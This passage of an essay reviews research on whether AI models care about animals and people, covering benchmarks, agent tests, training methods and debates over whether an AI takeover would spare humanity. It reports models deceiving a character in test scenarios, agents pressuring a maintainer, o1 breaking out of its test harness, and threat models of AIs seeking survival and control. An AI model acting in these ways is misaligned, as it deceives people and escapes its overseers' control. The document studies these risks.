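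AnimalHarmBench, presented in 2025, came closer to measuring how models respond unprompted. It has 1,850 questions from Reddit and 2,500 synthetic ones about 50 kinds of animal, and other language models judge whether each answer makes harm to animals more or less likely. Scores varied between models and between kinds of animal. Sentient Futures, the group behind the benchmark, later redesigned it to grade moral reasoning and renamed it ANIMA in 2026. A judge model now passes or fails each answer on up to 13 points, such as whether it mentions large-scale harm to animals when the user has not. OpenAI's o3 came first among five models with 69.4 per cent, according to the anonymous website *Which AI Cares Most About Animals?* On *MORU*, a related test of compassion more generally, GPT-5.2 scored 84.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.6 per cent, the lowest of ten models. All ten were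 weak at taking precautions over unfamiliar beings that might be able to feel.

Such scores need careful interpretation because the judge model has to decide what counts as a caring answer. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes a delicatessen owner who asked a model for three new sandwich recipes. The model supplied two with meat and one without, made no moral comment and scored zero. The paper defends the answer, arguing that the question involved no moral trade-off. Singer would presumably disagree, since two of the sandwiches required killing an animal. A simpler problem, which Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* points out, is that nearly any AI will say it cares about animals because that is the expected answer.

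### Dogs, pigs and people

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed comparison with human attitudes in *Speciesism in AI*. They used a model to write 1,003 short first-person remarks, such as one praising a soft pigskin jacket, and checked them by hand. They then asked 17 models whether each remark was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classed 86 per cent of the remarks as speciesist but only 34 per cent as wrong. They classed 49 per cent of the remarks about fur as wrong and 28 per cent of those about meat, which roughly matches what Western societies accept. Among the most common species in the remarks, the share classed as wrong was highest for rabbits (69 per cent) and lowest for sheep (27 per cent). The remarks described different uses of each animal, so some of this gap may reflect what people do with rabbits and sheep. Newer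 models were no more likely to class remarks as wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 30 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 4 for 21 per cent. There appear to be no published results on this benchmark for models released in 2026.

Models were more critical of speciesism when asked about it in general terms. A partly different set of seven models answered a standard questionnaire with items such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". On a seven-point scale, where a higher score means more speciesism, their average scores ranged from 1.8 to 3.3, compared with 3.6 for American adults. Models tend to reject speciesism as a principle while accepting ordinary farming, an inconsistency also common in people. However, the questionnaire was probably in their training data, and their scores may reflect the answers that researchers hope for.

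Whether models prefer dogs to pigs depends on the task. When Jotautaitė and colleagues asked which of two sinking boats to save, one with a dog and one with a pig, the models mostly declined to choose, whereas people favour the dog. But a preference appeared when the researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models objected to about 95 per cent of the prompts about cats, dogs and dolphins, but went along with 59 per cent of those about pigs, cows and chickens. They used euphemisms in 54 per cent of their replies about farmed animals and 22 per cent of the others. A model that treats dogs and pigs alike when asked to compare them may still follow human custom when each comes up separately.

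When humans were in one of the boats, the models favored them more strongly than people do. The table scores this preference across a series of choices between humans and animals, including one person against 100 animals. Zero means no preference for humans, and 14.97 means always saving them.

| | Humans over dogs | Humans over pigs |
|---|---|---|
| American children aged 5 to 9 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| American adults | 9.9 | 12.3 |
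| Seven language models | 13.4 to 15.0 | 14.3 to 15.0 |

This suggests that the models have learned to put humans first, rather than to favour whatever most resembles themselves. Jotautaitė and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they asked the models whether a human or a chimpanzee should get a life-saving medicine. When the two had equal mental abilities, all seven models were neutral, although people favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities, five models favoured the chimpanzee. The models may therefore save humans partly because they assume humans are cleverer, a reason that would count against humans if machines became cleverer than they are. The researchers call this interpretation provisional, since stressing mental ability in the question may have prompted the models to use it.

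### What developers ask for

Some developers publish the values they want their models to have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) includes the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally among the many considerations its Claude models should weigh when an action could cause harm. It doesn't specify how much an animal's interests should count against a user's wishes, so Claude could follow the document and still help someone cook lamb.

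Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues note in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) that the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risks to non-human welfare. The code does not prescribe a test for these risks, and a developer could acknowledge them without improving how its model treats animals.

### Training on compassion

Developers could also add text about compassion to a model's training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They generated about 3,000 documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions, and empathy for other species as something that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop. After training on these documents, the model scored 76.8 per cent on ANIMA. A version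 trained instead on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers scored 40.4 per cent. The comparison is uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text.

The gain did not last when Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained both versions further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the document-trained model had fallen to 47.9 per cent, against 41.7 for the other. After 5,000, the scores were 52.2 and 51.7, not a significant difference. Commercial post-training is far longer, though a company could also use far more documents about compassion. *Helpfulness Hurts* likewise reports that post-training reduces compassion that a model learned earlier, by an amount that depends on the domain.

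Although the documents never mentioned concern for humans, training on them also raised the model's scores for compassion towards people, compared with training on documents about urban density. The difference persisted after further training. This gives some support to the hopeful side of the animal analogy, since it resembles the spillover of parental care to puppies, except that it runs from animals to humans. But the evidence is a 15-question test of what one small model writes, so it cannot show that concern for one kind of being would spread to another in a model's actions.

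The way writers express concern for animals also seems to affect what a model learns. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) trained a still smaller model on pairs of passages that differed in one feature of style. Assertive passages made its later answers more favourable to animals, while cautious wording and concrete sensory description made them less favourable. The model apparently learned more from a plain statement that a hen's pain matters than from a description of her broken leg, though the description might move a human reader.

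### When sparing an animal costs something

To test how models act, Brazilek, Christoph and their colleagues had ten of them work as travel agents, with tools to search for experiences and buy tickets. In each of 13 scenarios, a user enthusiastically asked for something to do and did not mention animals. The option that best matched the request, such as a bullfight in Seville, harmed animals, but harmless alternatives were always available. A program recorded what the model bought.

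Random choice would have avoided the harmful options 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7 per cent of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19 per cent. The researchers accept that 65 per cent is a rough yardstick, because an agent acting only to satisfy the customer would choose the closest match. When the instructions said that the models worked for a company that valued "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, their rate of avoiding harmful options rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

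The models avoided some forms of animal use more than others. They avoided the harmful option 83 per cent of the time when it was swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1 per cent of the time when it was a marine park in Orlando. They avoided the harmful option more often for activities where a larger share of public discussion concerned animal welfare (a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). This is consistent with models learning from human text which activities people object to, though 13 scenarios are too few to establish it.

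In the travel test, the model had to notice the harm for itself. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) instead made explicit both the harm and the fuel needed to avoid it. Nine models each drove two simulated tractors harvesting corn. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it with no penalty or go round it, usually for 2 units of fuel out of a supply of about 200. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they all understood the controls. In one version, the instructions said that the crew's score would include its morality, without defining the word, while the other version did not mention morality. The table shows how often each model drove over what was in front of it.

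| Model | Animals, morality mentioned | Hay bales, morality mentioned | Animals, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | No comparable result |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
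| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

Most of the models that spared animals did not spare hay bales, so they were not just avoiding obstacles in general. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception and went round almost everything. The models' concern for animals depended heavily on the instructions. Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig is a living creature and that a moral agent would accept a loss to avoid it when morality counted towards the score, but that the pig was an obstacle the tractor could flatten without loss when it didn't. Even removing four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, cut Gemini's rate from 39 to about 4 per cent. When Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 and Haiku that their treatment of animals would affect the score, both drove over fewer than 1 per cent of them.

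All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and over boars more often than pigs. In Jotautaitė's writing task, models protected dogs and dolphins but accepted the killing of pigs. The categories differ, since dolphins are not much like opossums, but the contrast suggests that models adopt the customs of the role they are playing. On a farm, pigs are somebody's property, unlike boars. A model that does well on one test does not necessarily do well on another. Of the four models that took both agent tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best as a travel agent and worst in the tractor test.

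No animal died in either experiment, and some models remarked that the harvest was a game, so driving over a pig in it is weak evidence of how a model would treat a real one. The same caution applies to experiments in which people gave a robot electric shocks. But agents have also behaved badly towards people outside simulations. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had pressured a software maintainer.

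The evidence on agents comes largely from one small group of researchers, many of them at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, an organisation that wants AI to care about animals. Automatic scoring limits how much their views influence the results, but they chose the scenarios and decided what counted as harm. The tests also omit the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. Brazilek and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 5 from the harvest because a content filter left 26.5 per cent of its encounters unanswered.

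The travel test also lacks a human baseline. Tourists who say they worry about animals often buy the tickets anyway, so a human travel agent might book the bullfight as readily as GPT-5.5 did. The researchers plan to interview travel agents to find out.

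## Attempts to give machines a capacity for care

Most of the models in the harvest test spared animals when their instructions mentioned morality, and flattened nearly all of the animals when the instructions did not. Some researchers want to build machines with a concern that would not depend on instructions, and they look to the sources of human care for a design. But human care is selective, and robots that beg can exploit it, much as cuckoos exploit the care of other birds, so a machine that copied it faithfully might have the same faults.

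### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called for AI with "maternal instincts" at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton expects any clever AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, because both would help it reach its other goals. Hinton told Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, that people will not be able to control such a machine simply by outthinking it. He concludes that it must not want to take over.

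Hinton therefore looked for cases in which a less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he says the only one he knows is a baby controlling its mother. This control depends on traits that evolved in mothers. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones and other rewards encourage her to nurture it, and she genuinely cares about it. Hinton wants developers to build machines that care about people more than about themselves. He thinks technology executives wrongly picture AI as a brilliant assistant who takes orders, and that people would instead be in the baby's position.

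A machine that could rewrite its own code could delete its maternal instinct. Hinton replies that it would not want to, since most mothers would refuse to have their maternal feelings switched off, knowing that their baby would suffer. If one AI mother did turn against people, he expects the others to restrain it.

At a Toronto conference in 2026, Geoffrey Hinton called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He presented it again in October at a science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he also said there that people think they are smarter than chickens and so give them no rights. He evidently accepts the pessimistic reading of the animal analogy and hopes that the family is an exception.

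The baby may not be the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A dog can get its owner out of bed for a walk, though if Archer is right, it does so by triggering the same parental responses. "Control" also overstates what a baby does, since it can get its mother to feed it but can't make her hand over the scissors. Sparrow's complaint about kind owners applies to kind mothers too, because everything a baby has depends on its mother's goodwill. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, has a related worry. Boran (2026) reports in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* that she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

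### Chemistry, social pressure and method

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On this view, a machine could at best simulate caring, and Boran adds that simulated care guarantees nothing once incentives change. Other researchers agree with Thagard but think the problem goes beyond biochemistry. They argue that simulated emotion is strategic, in a reply excerpted in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*

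The point about chemistry is weaker than the point about incentives. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a robot arm works without blood. A machine might likewise care without oxytocin if something else did the same job. Among other things, hormones make looking after a baby rewarding, and developers can set a machine's rewards directly. But a machine rewarded for caring behaviour, whatever it is made of, may behave well only while the reward lasts.

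Critics also doubt that the maternal instinct exists in the form Hinton describes. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, notes that many women feel no immediate connection with their newborn and that the bond often develops over time. Hinton has mentioned the social pressure on mothers to care for their children.

If people come to love a baby partly by looking after it, there is some reason to hope that a machine that learns could come to care in a similar way. The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that AI researchers study caregivers of every kind, including grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers, many of whom did not give birth to the children they look after. Her wider range of examples also avoids Boran's complaint that Hinton treats care as naturally feminine. Social pressure is less promising, because it works on people who need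 the good opinion of those around them, and a machine much more powerful than those around it might not need their good opinion.

The most serious objection to Hinton's idea is that he has not explained how to give machines a capacity for care. When asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered, "Not really." IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers still have no reliable way to make a superintelligent system put human safety first.

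Even a successful copy of maternal care might have drawbacks. A mother usually puts her own child well ahead of other people's, so a machine with her instincts might devote itself to its own users and treat everyone else as a possible threat to them. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has also documented many societies in which mothers abandoned newborns when food or help was short, which conflicts with Hinton's description of a mother's care as unconditional. Copying a mother's response to her baby's cry would create another weakness. If a machine could not ignore a certain signal of human distress, anyone who learned to fake the signal could direct it, much as a cuckoo chick gets a warbler to feed it.

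### A network that learns to bring water

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tries to express part of the idea mathematically. He reverses the roles because he thinks a machine has to be brought up before it can be a mother. In his model, a "mother" network raises a "child" network in a tiny simulated world.

People in this world get thirsty and ask for water, and somebody must serve each request within two steps. The child can bring water, replace the water or carry on with its own task, which earns it a reward. During the upbringing, the mother blocks any harmful action and substitutes a correct one. The child learns to reproduce her judgements by scoring each action from 0 to 1, based on the lowest limit on harm it can still guarantee after taking that action. The child may choose only actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, an action with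 the highest score. It uses its own reward only to choose between the permitted actions.

The score takes account of what an action makes impossible later. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the child could carry on with its own task without hurting anyone at once, but it would then have no time to both replace the water and serve it. Carrying on scores 0.2, so the only permitted choice is to replace the water immediately.

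Balogh proves that if a learner's goal and inputs do not depend on what happens to the other person, it will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful. Care therefore has to come from outside the learner's own objective. He chose a veto because a large enough reward could outweigh a score that merely multiplied the child's own reward, but no reward can override a veto. In an experiment that added speech to the water world, protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

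This differs greatly from a mother's love. The veto overrules the child's preferences without changing them, so the child does not come to want people to have water. Hinton's argument about self-modification requires that the child would choose to keep the veto, and Balogh has no general result on whether it would. The guarantees also cover only worlds that somebody has described in advance, and the water world has just 27 types of situation.

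The child judges situations without reference to names, so it avoids the human fault of giving a familiar person's thirst more weight than a stranger's. When an action affects several people, the lowest score determines the result. But Balogh fixed the list of harms himself, and a need missing from it would not affect the child's judgments. The child also relies on the mother or a sensor to observe people's condition, so false observations could mislead it.

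### Humans as the parents

A different hope is that AI will honour humans because they made it, as many grown children honour their parents. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, another supplement to their book. Almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young ever care for their parents in only a few species. Such care is not universal even among primates.

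Yudkowsky and Soares trace the human habit of caring for elderly parents to a chain of circumstances. Human ancestors had long childhoods and lived in groups, and grown offspring stayed on to help raise their siblings. Old people remained useful because they could mind children and pass on knowledge. Keeping an elderly mother alive therefore indirectly helped her younger children or gave the next generation a grandmother. Cultures that taught respect for parents benefited for the same reason. An AI has no siblings or children who would benefit in this way.

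They also doubt that a machine would learn respect for parents from human text. This may be too dismissive, since language models do pick up human customs, but a model that can describe a custom may not be motivated to follow it.

They also argue that nearly succeeding might be worse than failing completely. A machine could care deeply about its creators in a slightly wrong way, for instance by keeping them alive against their will or preventing them from having children. Hinton's mothers raise the same problem, because a mother could be devoted to her children and still never let them grow up. A sense of duty to parents is also narrow. People owe it to their own parents, so a machine that felt it might honour only the few thousand employees of the company that made it.

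### Making "you" and "Bob" look alike

A more developed proposal is to copy the overlap between how the brain represents one's own experiences and other people's. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people who had made extreme sacrifices for strangers showed more of this overlap than others, and people with psychopathic traits showed less. Carauleanu and colleagues tried to increase the overlap in language models, hoping to make them more honest.

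The training starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one, the model is planning to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob is planning to steal the item and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers run the model on both prompts and record its activations, the numbers its internal units produce, at one layer. If the activations are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for the first prompt and *b*₁ to *b*ₙ for the second, the loss is the average of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)². Gradient descent adjusts a small set of added parameters to reduce this loss. The loss does not directly reward honest answers. The idea is that a model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it processes Bob as it processes itself, it should not mislead Bob either.

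To test this, Carauleanu and colleagues told each model that it was in a house with a burglar called Bob. Both wanted to steal an expensive object, and only the model knew which room it was in. Bob then asked where the expensive object was, and the researchers counted an answer as deceptive if it sent him to a room with a cheap object instead. They also tested the models on two scenarios that did not appear in the training, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table gives the share of deceptive answers.

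| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, with a request to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, before and after | 100% and 99.7% | 100% and 0% | 99.6% and 0% |
| Escape room, before and after | 98.8% and 59.2% | 98.8% and 6.6% | 100% and 0.5% |

These are large effects, especially since asking for honesty made no difference. The models lost little general ability, and the two larger ones scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point test. They could also still tell themselves from Bob. When Bob and the model had seen the same object in different places, the two smaller models always correctly identified where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95 per cent of the time.

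There are reasons for caution. Mistral, the smallest model, hardly improved in the treasure hunt. A workshop version of the paper reports a fall from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent for Mistral, so the starting rate may depend heavily on details of the test. For Gemma, the researchers at first measured overlap across the whole model and found no change. They found an increase only after switching to a different set of layers. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which proposes a more principled method, calls the technique "primarily intuition-driven" and points out that it depends on correctly identifying which activations represent self and other.

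Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation. A thief who suggests a room to himself will name the one with the valuables, so training that makes the Bob prompt look like the self prompt may teach a model to name that room whoever is asking. The treasure hunt and escape room scenarios are some evidence against this, but they too offer a choice between misleading Bob and helping him get what he wants.

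Even if the training produces honesty, an honest model need not care about anyone. In the main test, the model's honest answer helps Bob, a burglar. Somebody who cared about the owner of the house would tell Bob nothing, and might well lie to him. The loss also contains no term for anybody's welfare. It shrinks as the two sets of activations become alike, which could happen because the model treats Bob as well as it treats itself, or because it treats itself with as little concern as it treats Bob.

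Carauleanu and colleagues also trained simulated agents that moved around a flat space. One agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal and earned a reward for luring another to the wrong one. After overlap training, it behaved much more like an agent with no incentive to deceive, even though deception still earned a reward. Byrnes expects a learner to drop any overlap that its rewards do not support. This experiment does not settle whether he is right, because the researchers applied the overlap loss throughout this training, and the overlap might not have lasted without it.

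Self-other overlap could reduce one kind of selectivity, since models trained on prompts about Bob were also more honest with a burglar called Oliver. But it could also make models easier to exploit. Some suspicion of other people depends on remembering that their aims differ from one's own, and thieves could take advantage of a model that handed valuables to anyone who asked. Carauleanu and colleagues accept that many tasks require the distinction between self and other. An assistant that lost it might respond to a user's request for a flight home by trying to book one for itself.

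### Machines that can be hurt

In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argued in the journal *Science Robotics* that most work on artificial empathy omits feeling. Researchers train machines to recognise emotions and respond in suitable words, which a sociopath can also do. Christov-Moore and colleagues proposed making machines vulnerable by giving them something like a body that they had to maintain. A robot would then learn what harm means to others from what it means to itself.

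Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested a small version of this in 2024 with simulated agents. Each agent had to keep an internal state, comparable to its energy level, close to a target. In some runs an agent could observe its partner's state. In others the partner's state also affected its own, so that a partner low on energy made it worse off. The agents learned to help only when their states were coupled in this way, and not from observation alone.

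The result fits Balogh's theorem, because coupling makes the partner's condition part of the agent's own objective. But the agents' help falls short of compassion. Like the woman who hurries away from the whimpering dog, a coupled agent acts to improve its own state, and it could do that just as well by breaking the connection.

The experimenters wired the simulated agents together, but a machine would have to infer people's state from words, faces or sensors, and people can fake most of these. It would also care only about those someone had coupled it to. Making a machine vulnerable is a further risk, because it would then have its own reasons to protect itself. Hinton already fears that AI agents will try to stay alive, and this design would make survival one of their basic needs.

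### Copying the drives themselves

Byrnes wants to find out how human social instincts work before anyone tries to copy them. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of a series on AI that would learn much as the brain does, he proposes reverse-engineering these instincts as one route to AI safety. His main attempt so far is *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint that revises a 2024 essay.

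He divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts with no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions and drives that the genes specify. The difficulty is connecting them, which is essentially what Sutskever found mysterious. A child's cortex will eventually have some pattern of activity that means "she is insulting me", but the pattern has no label that the genes could use to link it to anger or shame.

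Byrnes proposes that crude inborn detectors train more sophisticated ones. An evolutionarily old visual area called the superior colliculus can respond to something roughly like a face. When it does, the brainstem directs attention to the source, and the amygdala learns which patterns in the cortex tend to occur at such moments. Later, those patterns can trigger the reaction without a face in view, such as when a person thinks about a friend. In his 2026 revision, Byrnes calls this the "social attention reflex", by analogy with the startle reflex. He presents the account as a sketch, and developers could not yet build a machine from it.

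If the account is right, people's sympathy for puppies and begging robots is a side effect of how the system learns, because a detector simple enough for genes to specify will respond to many things besides people. A machine with the same design would have the same problem. Developers might avoid some of it by training a detector on millions of labelled examples instead of using a rough template, but that precision would also keep the machine's sympathy from extending to other beings.

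Byrnes traces spite to the same set of instincts as compassion, friendship and the sense of justice, so copying the whole set could give a machine grudges as well as sympathy. Copying only the kind instincts would require knowing which those are and whether they work without the rest. For example, someone who never resents being cheated may be easier to exploit, and anger at cruelty may depend on some of the same circuits as the wish for revenge.

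## Whether a little concern would be enough, and would last

Developers may never manage to copy human compassion in full. Christiano thinks people might survive with much less, because keeping them alive would take so little of a very powerful AI's resources. He has in mind an AI that cares, at least slightly, whether the weaker agents that happen to exist get what they want, and he measures this concern by the share of its resources the AI would spend on it. Christiano calls it kindness, but Soares thinks that word suggests too much and calls it pseudokindness.

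Christiano believes humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on the preferences of weaker agents, with only a small part going to cows. This is plausible, since the world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, a millionth of that is a little over $100 million, and the RSPCA alone spends more. He understands Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, and he asks why they expect it to be a million times less kind than humans.

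But the RSPCA's budget has not saved farmed chickens. People spend far more on meat than on animal charities, and a weak motive to help animals gives them little protection against a stronger motive to harm them. Christiano's claim applies only when sparing the weaker party takes trivial effort.

### How far a trillionth would go

Suppose an AI captured all the Sun's light and gave people a trillionth of it. The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so people would get 380 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). That is roughly twenty times the energy humanity uses now, not counting the sunlight that warms the planet and grows its food. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, so 380 terawatts would replace only 0.2 per cent of it, and the seas would freeze. People might still survive in heated shelters. At about 100 watts each, 8 billion people need 0.8 terawatts of food, and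 crops that turned 1 per cent of lamplight into food would need 80 terawatts of light.

The same share of the output of many stars would give people much more energy. The table compares the energy they would get with the sunlight that now reaches Earth. Ten billion Suns would produce somewhat less energy than the Milky Way does.

| Share given to people | AI controls one Sun | AI controls 1,000 Suns | AI controls 10 billion Suns |
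|---|---|---|---|
| A millionth | 2,200 times | 2.2 million times | 22 trillion times |
| A billionth | 2.2 times | 2,200 times | 22 billion times |
| A trillionth | 0.2 per cent | 2.2 times | 22 million times |

An AI would control the Sun long before it controlled a thousand other stars, so it would have to spare Earth early and count on having more resources later. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the main drawback for the AI of keeping people alive would be a delay to its industrial expansion, probably of less than a month. Even protecting Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually use. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. An AI willing to give up a billionth might therefore preserve the living planet, while one willing to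 give up only a trillionth might keep people only as software. Christiano similarly thinks that at a trillionth it matters whether stored brains count as survival, but he doesn't think people would have to die at all at a billionth.

### Why a little might still fail

Christiano still puts the chance of a takeover killing billions at about 50 per cent, but he explains in the discussion of *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia* that his main reason is not that AIs would be completely indifferent to people. AIs that cared a little might fail to coordinate, or kill people in the fighting during a takeover. Keeping people alive might take a surprising amount of resources. An AI might also have another preference, such as spite, that conflicts with human survival.

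He also mentions AIs whose other goals scale with the resources they have. A reader of his post gave an example. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each person it kills, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself and 10 for each star it gives to people. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, far more than the 1,000 it would gain from using the Sun, so it would give up the Sun to spare them. It would never let them have a star for any other reason. But it would kill everyone if sparing them meant losing more than 8 million stars. A spacefaring civilisation might eventually reach something like a billion trillion stars, and a billionth of those is a trillion. If the delay lost the AI even a ten-thousandth of that trillion, or 100 million stars, it would kill everyone rather than wait.

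Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that AIs that had seized power would have some small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because other powerful beings paid them to. He puts the chance that such a motive exists and is strong enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people at about 70 per cent. It could fail if the AI was impatient or, as often happens with people, never acted on such a minor wish. Including deaths from the takeover itself, he expects about half of humanity to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. The reader who offered the example found the reasoning sensible but put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, call extinction overwhelmingly more likely. These are all personal judgements, and they differ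 mostly because people disagree about whether the motive would exist.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky disputes a simpler reason some people give for expecting Earth to survive, which is that the solar system is too big for a superintelligence to need one small planet. He imagines an AI that builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. The AI would lose about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output by leaving a hole to keep Earth lit. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 unless he wants to, even though he can afford it.

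Yudkowsky's figure is the smallest possible loss of sunlight, since it assumes a hole that follows Earth round its orbit. A permanent gap along the whole orbit would lose about 1/24,000 of the Sun's light. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that an AI that spared life would also give up the energy it could get by burning it. By a calculation he quotes from memory, burning a square metre of living things releases about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. This one-off gain of about ten days' sunlight would matter only to an AI in a great hurry.

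People could not rely on buying their sunlight either. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But he assumed that both countries go on existing. He did not show that the weaker side's work is worth more than the land and energy it uses, and horses' work stopped being worth that much when cars arrived.

The argument assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because he thinks a company whose AI settled for one solar panel would build a more ambitious AI. He also cites a security test of OpenAI's 2024 model o1, in which the server it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started a new copy of the server and had it print the answer. This is fair evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but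 persistence at a set task is different from wanting all the sunlight.

If the assumption holds, Yudkowsky has a good answer to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system. That answer doesn't affect Christiano's position, which relies on the AI caring slightly. Yudkowsky himself says that an AI that wanted people alive would hardly need a large solar system, since 800 gigawatts would power every human body.

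### What counts as giving people what they want

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in exactly the right way, but he doubts that it would. An AI might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people would survive making them. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

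In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list more possibilities. An AI might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or let those values change but steer them towards its own strange tastes. It might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. These are illustrations, not predictions, but they show that "caring about what people want" could mean many different things.

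Soares even doubts that humans are pseudokind, which Christiano's argument takes as an observed fact. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into beings that understood friendship. If people met a young alien civilisation, he expects they would teach it about friendship rather than carry out its wishes.

The way people treat pets mostly supports Soares. A dog may want to roam, mate and eat chocolate cake. Its owner keeps it on a lead, has it neutered and puts the cake out of reach, partly for the dog's health and partly for convenience. Breeders have gone further and changed what dogs want, so that border collies are keen to herd sheep. Many dogs live long and comfortable lives this way, but their own wishes had little influence on how people arranged those lives.

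Wild animals are a better example for Christiano, who says that respecting others' preferences usually involves respecting their independence. People who set up a nature reserve mostly leave the animals in it alone. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the same debate, suggested that the simplest form of pseudokindness would be to give weaker beings some resources and not interfere. But a gazelle that is left alone is still exposed to lions and parasites. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people with enough power would change nature, removing the mosquitoes that kill children and at least giving an anaesthetic to animals that larvae are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to change some things about it.

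Serving a weaker being only on its own terms has drawbacks too. The computer scientist Conitzer has written imaginary memoirs of humans aligned with ants, meaning they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. In one version, the humans fail to stop a disease from spreading because they never took time to learn about the world. A helper sometimes needs to know more than the being it helps, but this knowledge also gives it more opportunity to overrule that being.

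Unlike dogs and ants, people could object in words to what an AI did to them. Christiano is probably right that helpers would drop a plan if the people it was meant to help regarded it as murder, but helpers have a worse record of heeding objections to less extreme harm. Canadian officials took Indigenous children to boarding schools even though their parents often objected, and many of the officials believed they were doing the children good.

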